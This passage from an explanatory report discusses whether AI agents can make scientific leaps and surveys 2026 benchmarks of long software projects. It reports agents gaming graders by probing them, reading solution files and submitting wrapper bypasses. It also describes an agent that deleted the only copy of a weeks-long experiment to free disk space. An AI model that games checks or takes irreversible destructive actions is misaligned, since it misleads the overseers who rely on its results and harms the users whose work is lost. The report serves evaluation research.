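Farmer calls this identity abduction, which means proposing that two separately developed structures are the same object. The case has weaknesses. A person supplied the search strategy, the same workflow produced and checked the idea, and nobody has repeated the checks independently. The connection may also not be new. Balani and Panda mention a related worry from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, that models only appear to perform abduction because their training texts are full of explanations people have already worked out. For someone who wants to use an agent, how the model reached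 an explanation matters less than whether the explanation is new and survives testing, and Farmer's single case doesn't establish either.

Even if we accept the case, it refutes only the claim that all abduction needs a body. The model connected two existing pieces of mathematics and added no new assumption about nature, so it did not jump in Zahavy's sense. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle might be an identity abduction, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as one quantity. That would bring Farmer's account closer to Einstein, but the suggestion leaves out the principle's extension to light. Farmer doesn't expect the account to cover hypotheses about causes and mechanisms, and allows that theories based on physical interaction may be right about those.

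### When a theory costs too much to keep

Max Planck's work of 1900 is a better candidate for a jump without a body. Physicists wanted to know how much energy a hot object radiates at each frequency. Classical physics gave every possible vibration of the radiation the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. The number of possible vibrations grows with the square of the frequency, so the total energy came out as infinite. Planck assumed instead that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant of nature. The average energy per vibration then becomes

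hν / (exp(hν/kT) − 1).

At low frequencies this hardly differs from the classical result. It gives 95% of the classical value when hν is a tenth of kT but less than 0.05% when hν is ten times kT, and the total stays finite.

Since Planck had no need to imagine falling or any other sensation, Balani and Panda look for the missing ingredient elsewhere. They argue that abduction begins when a theory can no longer afford to keep its rules. Physicists can live with a 2% discrepancy by blaming the measurements or the approximations, but they cannot live with an infinite answer for something they can measure. They then turn this into a physical requirement. If C is the physical cost of a computation and ε is the size of the error in its result, a system capable of real abduction must satisfy

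∂C/∂ε > 0.

This condition means that bigger errors must require more energy. Language models don't satisfy it, because a wrong answer takes no more energy to produce than a right one. Balani and Panda also cite Ahmed Gamal Eldin's tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about the next token barely changed.

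The argument depends on using "cost" in two senses. Planck's failures took years of his work, but nobody has shown that his brain used more energy because classical physics was wrong. Balani and Panda's formal result also covers only a model on its own. They prove that its uncertainty depends only on its weights, sampling settings and context. In an agent, a failed test changes the context, and the agent keeps using tokens until the test passes or something stops it. An agent therefore uses more tokens on errors that a check can detect than on correct work.

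Gamal Eldin's results point to a weakness where no such check exists, because the model's uncertainty gives little warning that it is dealing with something unfamiliar, but the results come from older models. Balani and Panda have not tested their prediction that systems with the right kind of cost would form better hypotheses, and they limit the claim to the physical sciences.

The history in this argument is also doubtful. Planck had a formula that fitted the measured spectrum by October 1900, and two months later he introduced units of energy to explain why it worked. The infinite total energy predicted by classical physics became famous only later, as the "ultraviolet catastrophe", a name that dates from 1911. Planck seems to have started with a good fit and then looked for assumptions to justify it. That makes the case less dramatic and somewhat more encouraging for agents, which can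 already fit a curve and propose reasons for its shape.

### Small steps and large leaps

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) makes another argument against invention by language models, one that doesn't depend on bodies. It describes a model as a large collection of memorised templates. On this view, a model can solve problems whose solutions appear in its training data, and close variants of them, but goes wrong when a task takes it far from them. Ruthenis expected models to become very useful tools but not to innovate by themselves. People who hold this view often add that technology advances in leaps, and give the example that the aeroplane did not come from gradual improvements to the carriage.

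Ruthenis wrote in the March 2025 essay that its predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics, and the proofs of 2026 have brought AI much closer to that. Another of the essay's points has held up better. Ruthenis noted that in one widely reported AI discovery, scientists had chosen a problem they already knew was promising, then picked the correct hypothesis from those the model generated. Ruthenis estimated that choosing the problem was about 90% of the work.

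When people call language models incremental, they can mean that models write one token at a time, that they stay close to known ideas, or that they keep the old axioms. Writing one token at a time doesn't limit what a model can express. Einstein's papers are also sequences of words. A model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and its standard output formula gives every token a probability above zero, so every text has a probability above zero too. A few tokens can also express a large conceptual change. For example, "Suppose that energy comes only in fixed units" is about ten tokens long and contradicts a basic assumption of classical physics.

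Staying close to known ideas limits language models in practice, and how much it limits them depends on whether the steps towards a new idea can be checked. Suppose an idea is twelve steps away, and at each step a model has ten plausible options, only one of which leads towards the idea. If the model chooses at random, it will reach the idea on average once in a trillion attempts. If a check can identify the right option at each step, the model needs at most 120 trials.

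Many apparent leaps look like the second case up close. The aeroplane came from gliders and light engines that people had gradually improved, not from the carriage. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, seems a leap from the simplest neural networks, but researchers had already been using its central mechanism in machine translation for three years and could measure whether each change helped. Einstein had far fewer such checks. His 1913 theory was more complicated than Newton's and still failed to explain the orbit of Mercury.

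A system that keeps its old axioms can reach only conclusions that follow from them. No valid proof from Euclid's axioms will produce a triangle whose angles add up to more than 180 degrees. Likewise, a program that only derived theorems from classical physics would never have arrived at Planck's units of energy. But a language model isn't such a program. Its training texts describe many cases of people giving up an axiom, and it can write down the opposite of any assumption it can state. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) reports a formal test in which several models abandoned their usual answer when the rules excluded it, although the researchers had supplied those rules.

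### What would follow if Zahavy were right

If Zahavy's argument is sound, the limit applies to models that work only with text, and he suggests a way past it. Video generators such as Google's Veo show an apple falling because unsupported objects usually fall in their training videos. Google's Genie produces scenes in which a user or an agent can act. Zahavy hopes that a more physically consistent system like this, which he calls a world model, would let an AI cut the cable of an imagined lift and learn from what happened next.

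This may not be enough for his own example. A world model trained on ordinary scenes might show objects floating in a falling lift, but Newton's equations already imply that. It could not show light dropping by less than the width of a proton, because no video has recorded it. An agent that writes its own physics simulation has a similar problem, since the simulation will contain only the laws the agent put into it. Either could help suggest a pattern or rule out a bad guess, but the step from familiar cases to all of physics would still have to come from somewhere else.

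Zahavy also raises a problem of intent, which a world model would not obviously solve. A theorem-proving system normally receives a conjecture to prove, whereas Einstein decided for himself that the conflict between Newton's gravity and field theories deserved the years of work that led to general relativity. Zahavy suggests that automated inventors may need strong beliefs about how the world ought to be, such as Kepler's conviction that the Sun belonged at the centre. At present, a person usually provides the goal and much of the reason to think a particular contradiction matters.

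Zahavy limits his argument about bodies to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics needs jumps too, but that mathematicians explore formal systems instead of physical situations. AI proofs therefore can't refute his argument about bodies, though they can show whether models have new ideas of other kinds. A coding agent can act directly on the software it is studying by running it, breaking it and observing the result. It usually has much less contact with the people who will use the software. A warehouse system may pass every test and still send staff to shelves they can't reach, and someone who has been in the warehouse would have to point that out.

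## Benchmarks of long software projects

It is easier to test whether agents can finish long projects than whether they can make research leaps, because researchers can assign a project and run the software the agent produces. The tests that several groups ran in 2026 differ in how they measure project length, how strictly they grade the results, and how much time they allow.

### How METR times a task

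To measure time horizons, METR first hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asked them to work fast. It paid them extra for speed or success, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. If the slowest person gives up instead, the length drops to the square root of 2 × 4, or about 2.8 hours, although the task is no easier. Counting only successes can therefore make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

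METR's staff then check for attempts in which the agent passed the automatic grader without doing the intended work, and correct the scores. Software then finds the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, which makes a family of 16 count as four tasks.

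The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate s:

horizon at s = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% success the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon depends heavily on β, the steepness of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and implies a horizon of a little over one hour at 80%.

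### From minutes to a working week

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, a member of METR's staff.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
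| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The newest time-horizon estimate is about a working week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes this figure from The Information's account of METR's November update and reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months.

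The intervals widen down the table because the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. Before the November update, METR had 228 tasks. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It believes that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. In May, METR began warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable, and Kinniment and colleagues later added the longer tasks.

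The shape of the curve can also make a better record produce a shorter horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon with all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes, the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The curve has only one slope, so a few careless failures on easy tasks make it flatter everywhere, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

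The choice of tasks matters even more. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR found no sign of cheating and attributes the difference to a few optimisation tasks that suit the model. GPT-5's horizon rose from just over two hours to more than three and a half when METR changed its task set and testing software. A horizon of "a week" could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two. Errors of this size are much too small to explain the growth from minutes to many hours.

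### Twenty projects in SWE-Marathon

The longest of METR's earlier tasks was 30 hours. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 projects that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve rebuilding or extending existing software, such as Kubernetes, which companies use to run programs across many servers. Five involve imitating products such as Excel. The remaining seven involve machine learning or optimisation.

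One project is a chat service like Slack. It must run on three servers that share their data, and also accept users of IRC, an older chat system. Each message in a channel must get the next number in an unbroken sequence, even when people write through different servers at the same time. The grader shuts down one server and checks that the other two keep working. It also shuts down Redis, a program that can pass messages between the servers, and requires messages to arrive by another route within five seconds. After 143 automatic checks of this kind, a separate AI agent opens the service in a browser and tries to sign up, find a channel and post.

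In one attempt, the servers and protocols passed their checks, but in the browser test a registration window covered the screen and nobody could get past it. The final mark is the lower of the two results, so the attempt failed.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their makers' harnesses. Each combination attempted every project five times, for a total of 1,300 attempts, with time limits of two to ten hours. No combination passed in more than 30% of its attempts. An attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average, but the models wrote only about 150,000 of them, or about 0.5%. Nearly all the rest was text that the harness sent again at every step.

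These figures are from June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. METR's curve gives a rough idea of how they would perform. The horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which predicts 33% success on a 40-hour task and 11% on a 400-hour one. The June results broadly fit that range. With the same β, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 400-hour tasks. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the tasks METR used to fit the curve, but they suggest that current models would do noticeably better than the June models and still fail most of the longest projects.

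The marking is also strict. The Kubernetes project has about 3,600 tests, and an agent that fails any one of them scores zero. If each test had an independent 99.9% chance of passing, the agent would pass them all less than 3% of the time. Real tests are not independent, since one fault can break hundreds of them, but an agent can do a lot of useful work and still score zero.

### Attempts to game the grader

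An agent asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, might submit a thin wrapper around an existing compiler instead. SWE-Marathon's compiler project forbids this, and its grader checks for it. In 13.8% of all attempts, agents took at least one step towards a shortcut of this general kind, such as reading a solution file or probing the grader. In 10.2%, the submitted work contained a clear bypass. The grader caught all 132 of these, so they didn't raise the scores. Desai and colleagues identified the shortcuts partly with an AI judge and treat the rates as minimums because some gaming leaves no trace.

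GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gaming also made up a larger share of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, than in Codex (57% versus 24%). For anyone who relies on an automatic test to approve an agent's work, how hard the test is to game may matter as much as how much it covers.

### How the June attempts failed

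Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures from half of the projects. The agent submitted faulty code in 42% of them, ran out of time in 31%, gamed the grader in 15% and stopped early in 8%. Poor self-checking was the main cause in only 4%, though all but two of the failures showed some sign of it. Better tests by the agent might therefore have exposed the fault before it submitted the work.

Agents also repeated themselves, and one made the same tool request 877 times in a row. With Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the pass rate fell from 42% in attempts with the shortest stretches of repetition to 3% in those with the longest. When Terminus 2 summarised the earlier conversation, none of the 71 attempts passed, compared with 8.9% of its other attempts. Repetition and summaries may not have caused these failures, since hard projects produce more of both.

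### Credit for unfinished work

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which Li and colleagues released in July 2026 and revised in October, gives partial credit. They divide each of its 46 tasks into parts and calculate an overall reward,

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

where r for each part is a mark between 0 and 1, and w is the part's weight. Many tasks begin with a project that the researchers have deliberately broken, such as a program for finding floods in satellite images. The agent can see a few simple tests. Most of the marks depend on hidden ones, which may rename data fields, remove values or rotate images, so a repair that fits only the visible examples scores badly.

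Seventeen models each tried every task once, with a limit of 90 minutes. Li and colleagues count a reward of 0.95 as a pass, and 50 of the 782 runs reached it. Another 241 runs achieved almost nothing, with rewards below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress, and 90 of them earned at least 0.75. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks but had an average reward of 0.51. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed 15.2% each.

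Time ran out in 79% of the unsuccessful runs. Most of these were far from finished, since no model's timed-out runs averaged a reward above 0.35. In 14 other runs, the agent earned a reward of at least 0.75 but stopped by itself with time left, leaving hidden faults in its work. On one task, seven models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes remaining.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents often get individual actions right but can't turn them into finished work in time. The low pass rates are partly due to the design, because the researchers repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the 17 models, under the same 90-minute limit and adjusted the tasks until they were hard enough. The results are weak evidence of how the agents would have done with a full day.

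### Lengthening a task until success collapses

Long projects usually differ from short ones in more than length, so for HORIZON, a benchmark from April 2026, Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks while keeping them the same kind. They measure length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has a length of eight, even if a real agent takes more actions. They lengthened database and operating-system tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as another filter or permission check. For tasks on websites and with simulated robots, they joined several short tasks into one.

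Wang and colleagues found no single task length at which agents break down. As tasks grew longer, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet performed fairly well at first and then failed abruptly. On website tasks they failed after only a small increase in length, while database and operating-system tasks could be lengthened further. They failed soonest on robot tasks, where an agent that reliably moved one coloured cube could fail completely when it had to carry out three steps in sequence.

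Success rates that hold steady and then collapse suggest that each part gets harder as the whole task grows, as Zhao found with chains of arithmetic. If each part carried a fixed risk of error, success would follow the pⁿ formula and drop most at the start. The inference is weaker for the joined tasks, because an agent could in principle do them one at a time and METR wouldn't count them as long.

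A larger context window would not prevent all of these failures. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a shopping agent filtered for new goods, visited many pages and then put a refurbished item in the basket, even though the requirement for a new item was still in its context.

### The first mistake

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues looked for where each run first went wrong. Two people independently read each of the 2,518 runs and marked the earliest decision that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and took the agent off every path to a solution. They agreed fairly well, and a third person settled most of the disagreements.

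Agents never detected the first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one. When they did detect it, they usually did so after an error message, and without one they caught it in only about one run in seven. In 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a supervisor who read only the agent's final message would often have no reason to suspect a failure.

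Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks with the help of tests and error messages. Agents on general terminal tasks usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had less feedback on whether a repair had worked and solved only 19%. This is good evidence for spending human effort on tests before an agent starts, at least for requirements that a test can check.

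Mistakes came in clusters. In software work, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. Part of that gap would appear even if no mistake caused another, because hard tasks have more mistakes throughout. But AI judges that traced individual mistakes classed 58% of those in the first third of a run as not caused by earlier ones, and only 39% of those in the last third.

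Invalid commands and repeated actions were common, but most resulted from earlier problems. In 46% of the runs that failed, the first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning. This is compatible with SWE-Marathon's figures, which classify most failures by how they ended, because a bad plan in the first hour can lead to faulty code or a timeout in the eighth. In about 43% of failed runs, however, the trouble built up gradually with no single turning point, so correcting one early error wouldn't have rescued those runs.

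### What a pass means

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real problems from open-source projects and uses automatic tests to grade an agent's repairs. METR examined whether such repairs were good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected half of the repairs that had passed, citing poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. At that rate, an agent whose repairs pass the tests 80% of the time would produce an acceptable repair 40% of the time.

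To fix the empty-search bug, for example, an agent might add the same special case in five places instead of correcting the one function they all use. Tests of the program's behavior wouldn't detect the duplication, because the search would work correctly. But the next developer to change the search would have to find and update all five places.

An agent whose change is rejected may still be capable of better work. Maintainers also send back changes written by people, who then revise them, and an agent can respond to review comments too. A team can write its conventions into the agent's instructions. But someone still has to recognise that the code will be awkward to maintain and decide whether that matters.

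An agent can also pass a benchmark task while causing damage that the score doesn't reflect. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The build then succeeded, and the benchmark recorded the task as solved. The researchers found only 65 unsafe actions across 2,518 runs, but three quarters were irreversible, so a team that gives agents access to valuable data needs backups and tight permissions whatever the benchmark scores are.

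### Work that happens before and after the test

In SWE-Marathon, 11 people wrote the instructions, graders and a working solution for each project, so they had decided what to build and how to recognise success before any agent started. Most of the projects also copy existing software, whose designers had already settled many smaller questions. The scores measure how well an agent builds something after people have made these decisions.

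Ordinary requests are less clear. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to list "churned" customers, meaning those who have left. The request doesn't define the term, so the agent counts everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days. Its query runs without errors, even though the company uses another definition. A new employee might make the same guess, but could also ask a colleague. Benchmarks with automatic marking rarely give an agent anyone to ask, so they rarely measure whether it knows when to ask.

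These benchmarks also end too early to measure maintenance. SWE-Marathon grades the files as they stand after at most ten hours. The agent never has to add a feature requested later, replace an outdated library or fix a fault that appears only with a year of real data. A poor early design can be the largest cost in a real project, but it barely affects the score, even if developers would have to rewrite the program in six months.

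Tests in which a single agent works alone from fixed instructions also don't measure how well it would work with other people. In a company, two teams may want incompatible things from the same program, a colleague may edit a file while the agent is working on it, and a customer may change their mind after seeing the first version.

### Reasons the scores may be too low

The harness caused some of the failures. Li and colleagues ran nearly all their models in Terminus 2, which did poorly in SWE-Marathon. In that benchmark, 32% of Terminus 2's tool requests repeated an earlier request from the same attempt, compared with 4% of Claude Code's, and Terminus 2 produced 63 of the 83 timeouts that Desai and colleagues examined closely. GPT-5.5 typically used 0.4 million tokens per attempt in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. A company would normally pick the harness that suits its model.

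The time limits are also artificial. Desai and colleagues didn't tell agents how long they had, so an agent couldn't plan differently for two hours than for ten. More time would help some runs, but extra effort doesn't guarantee success. When the researchers compared attempts at the same projects, the 20% that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the 20% that used the most passed 8.3% of the time.

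Most headline scores also come from a single attempt at each task, while a user can run several and keep the best. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to detect whether a run had gone wrong. Using Scout to choose among several runs of each task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. This method multiplies the cost and helps only if at least one run succeeds.

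The models tested in these benchmarks go out of date quickly. HORIZON's results cover two models from 2025, and SWE-Marathon's best systems are at least one generation old. Progress in one field also doesn't reliably predict progress in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics index run by the research organisation Epoch AI, but scored 164 on Epoch's software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

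Even the newest models can score well on benchmarks and still fall short at real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

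## Laboratory tests of forming new explanations

To test whether a model can form a new explanation, researchers need a problem whose answer they can recognise but that isn't in the model's training data. Famous discoveries such as Einstein's are unsuitable because every modern model has been trained on accounts of them. Several groups therefore built artificial problems in 2026, from small mathematical structures to invented worlds. The problems differ most in how much of the explanation the researchers supply in advance.

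### A default answer that the rules exclude

Shi and colleagues divide Zahavy's jump, the move from evidence to new basic assumptions, into four steps. First, a thinker starts with a default, the most natural way to fill in what the data leave open. Second, some constraint rules out the default, and the thinker has to build a different structure that fits. Third, the thinker compares this structure with later observations. Fourth, the thinker makes a chain of jumps, with each answer becoming part of the data for the next. The researchers define all four steps mathematically but test only the first two in experiments.

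Their smallest problem describes a signal pipeline with three stages. The first and last stages have exactly one state each. Nobody has observed the middle stage, and the model has to say which states it contains. One operation carries the signal into the middle stage and another carries it out. A third operation, with the made-up name "fen", rearranges the middle states under three rules:

- If the signal enters the middle stage and fen then runs, the signal stays where it entered.
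- Running fen just before the signal leaves does not change the output.
- Running fen twice puts every state back where it started.

The default is a middle stage with a single state, which fen leaves unchanged. This satisfies all three rules and matches the data. Shi and colleagues then add two requirements: fen must move at least one state, and the middle stage can have at most three states. By the first rule, fen can't move the state where the signal enters. If fen moves a second state, it must bring that state back on the second run, so the second state has to swap places with a third. The middle stage therefore needs exactly three states, one that stays put and two that swap, and the model can choose only their names.

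Guessing is unlikely to produce this answer. The model may submit up to four states. A stage with n states has n possible entry points, and fen can leave the remaining states alone or swap some in pairs. This gives 1 + 2 + 6 + 16 = 25 possible designs for stages of one to four states. Only three are correct, one for each choice of entry point, so a random guess succeeds 12% of the time. With m such stages in a row, the chance of guessing them all correctly is at most 0.12^m, which is below 1 in 40,000 for five stages.

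Larger problems need a general definition of the default. The researchers take one from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. Its left and right Kan extensions are two standard ways to fill a gap using only the data. In a three-stage pipeline, the left extension makes the hidden stage a copy of the inputs, and the right extension makes it a copy of the outputs. If five inputs lead to two outputs, the default hidden stage has either five states or two.

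A language model might have a different default, so the researchers also gave each model the same problems without the extra requirements and recorded its answers. In other control problems, only the default met the requirements, for instance because they allowed only one middle state. A program that always returned the default would pass every control and fail every problem whose requirements ruled it out.

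### Results from fourteen models

Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models on 259 problems. On versions that excluded the default answer, the models gave it only once in 13,300 answers. On the main set of trials, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the default in 106 of 108 answers when nothing ruled it out. When extra requirements ruled it out, they gave the correct alternative in 159 of 162 answers. They also passed all 54 controls.

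The figure of one in 13,300 is less impressive than it sounds, because a wrong answer also counts as leaving the default. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answer without written reasoning, broke a rule in 2,385 of their 2,416 answers. Models that reasoned first rarely broke a rule and mostly failed by running out of tokens. When the researchers raised the limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four models, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 82%. Reasoning mattered more than size. Qwen3 8B, which reasons before answering and has about a ninth as many weights as the Llama model, solved 77% of the original chain problems, compared with 1% for Llama.

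These results refute the crude form of the doubt about originality, that a language model always falls back on the most natural continuation. They bear less on Zahavy's own argument, because the three-state answer follows by deduction once the two requirements are stated, and Zahavy already thinks models are increasingly good at deduction. An ordinary program that checked every possible design handled the six smaller chain problems in about two seconds or less.

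Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, neither of which Einstein had. An equivalent pipeline test would give the model a puzzling signal and leave it to work out that fen must move something. It might also leave the model to decide whether states and maps were the right way to describe the pipeline.

The researchers' examples for the last two steps come closer to this. If the middle stage can have four states, a second answer also fits, with an extra state that fen does not move. A later observation could then rule out the three-state answer by showing that two signals enter at different unmoved states. In another example, a later constraint allows only one unmoved state, so a model that had settled on four states would have to reconsider that decision before going further. Einstein's mistaken assumption of 1913 had a similar effect.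 Shi and colleagues' results don't show how readily models reconsider such decisions, because each trial was a separate request.

Farmer has proposed a test in which the system must find the idea itself. The system would receive scientific figures, some with known matches in other fields and some with lookalikes whose mathematics differs. It would have to either propose a match and try to refute it, or decline to propose one.

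### Noticing a change and explaining it

One wrong answer can show that a calculator isn't following the usual rules without showing which rules it is following. If it gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, instead of 14, it might be working from left to right or adding before it multiplies. Telling these apart takes at least one more sum, such as 2 × 3 + 4, which gives 10 when worked from left to right and 14 when the addition is done first.

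*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tested models on harder problems of this kind. Its framework, Elenchos, starts with a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a small language that computes by substituting expressions into one another. It pairs this with a second version whose rules may have changed. The model has to decide whether the two systems differ and then infer which rule changes would explain the difference in behaviour.

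Models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify the hidden cause. They did much worse when several changes interacted, and often found only some of them. Interacting changes are harder to identify because one can hide the effect of another, so testing each one separately may be misleading. Letting the models reason more helped only modestly, although Steiglechner and colleagues describe that finding as preliminary.

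Debugging has the same structure. An agent that sees a failing test has detected a change but must still find the cause. If two faults interact, it may repair one, see no improvement and wrongly undo the repair. Elenchos is closer to abduction than the pipeline problems are, because the model must propose the rules itself. But the explanation is always a modification of a system the model has already been given, so it doesn't require a new kind of concept.

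### An invented world with a misleading theory

In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a world in which the agent needs an idea that appears nowhere in its instructions or instruments. The world contains 36 visible objects spread over five areas of work, including production, signalling and shipping. The agent can move around, read instruments, wait or maintain objects, and these actions count toward a limit of 200. The world resets after each cycle of 24 moments, and only the agent's notes survive. The agent receives instrument readings but no score or hints.

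A free introduction teaches the agent the theory that each object is a separate worker with its own rate of work. The theory fits the introductory cases exactly, but afterwards odd readings appear in all five areas, and most of the world goes silent at the end of every cycle.

The real explanation is that 36 objects share a smaller number of hidden workers. Several objects can belong to one worker, which serves them one at a time. Someone who watched a single object might conclude that it was slow or faulty, and could explain every other object in a similar way. At the end of each cycle, scheduled maintenance reduces the number of workers to nine, so at most nine objects can be active at once. The agent's own maintenance can also move an object from one worker to another.

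To explain the world fully, an agent has to give up the theory it was taught, propose the hidden link between objects, and redescribe the readings in terms of workers instead of objects. Li and colleagues looked for these three changes in the agent's notes. They also counted 18 smaller findings, each of which required the agent to produce the evidence and write down what it implied. The agent then had to predict three instrument readings after an intervention it had never seen. A script can collect all the readings needed for this prediction with 39 actions that count toward the limit, so the limit of 200 should leave plenty of room for mistakes.

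The researchers ran four versions of the experiment. The agent received a document that described the hidden law in general terms, records from different areas set side by side, both, or neither. Eleven models played every version on twelve variants of the world.

On average across models, agents without the document gave up the taught theory in 46% of runs. None of the eleven models proposed the hidden link or redescribed the world in terms of workers. When evidence was scattered, the document raised the number of maintenance experiments from 5.0 to 14.8 per run. But it added only about one finding out of 18 across both ways of presenting the evidence, and setting the records side by side added about half a finding. No agent got all three predictions right within 200 actions.

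The researchers also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on four variants of the world, each in its maker's own harness. The table shows the average number of findings, out of 18, for selected systems when the evidence was scattered.

| System | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
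| Claude Opus 5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 7.8 | 7.2 |

The three best systems found no more with the document than without it. The small drops may be chance, especially for the last two systems, but a missing vocabulary was evidently not their main obstacle. Without the document, Claude Fable 5.1 redescribed the world in terms of workers in five of its eight runs. In one of these, it predicted two of the three readings exactly and missed the third by one. This is the closest any agent came in these experiments to building a new description of a world by itself, but even this agent never stated the hidden link that completes the explanation.

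The models failed partly because they explored poorly. Only 11 of 512 runs across the eleven models contained all the planned evidence for even one of the three changes. But even when the researchers gave a model the scripted route's complete record in a single prompt, it still failed to make an exact prediction.

Longer runs helped somewhat. With 600 actions, Claude Fable 5.1 made one exact prediction, in the version with both the document and the combined records. GPT-5.6 Sol had 2,000 actions in a simpler harness, but it found its last new evidence by action 168 and then mostly waited. Li and colleagues also tried a harness that made agents keep rival explanations and screen each next test by which of them it could refute. The number of runs without an experiment fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but the gain was about a quarter of a finding, too small to distinguish from chance.

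The researchers have not yet tested people in this world, so we can't conclude from the low scores that human scientists would do better. Requiring an exact prediction is also a strict test, since an agent could understand most of the law and still get one reading wrong.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, has human results for comparison. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. This requires induction from very few examples, with some abduction, because many rules could fit the same pairs. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a yearly contest on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

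ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without rules or a stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all of the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both models were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

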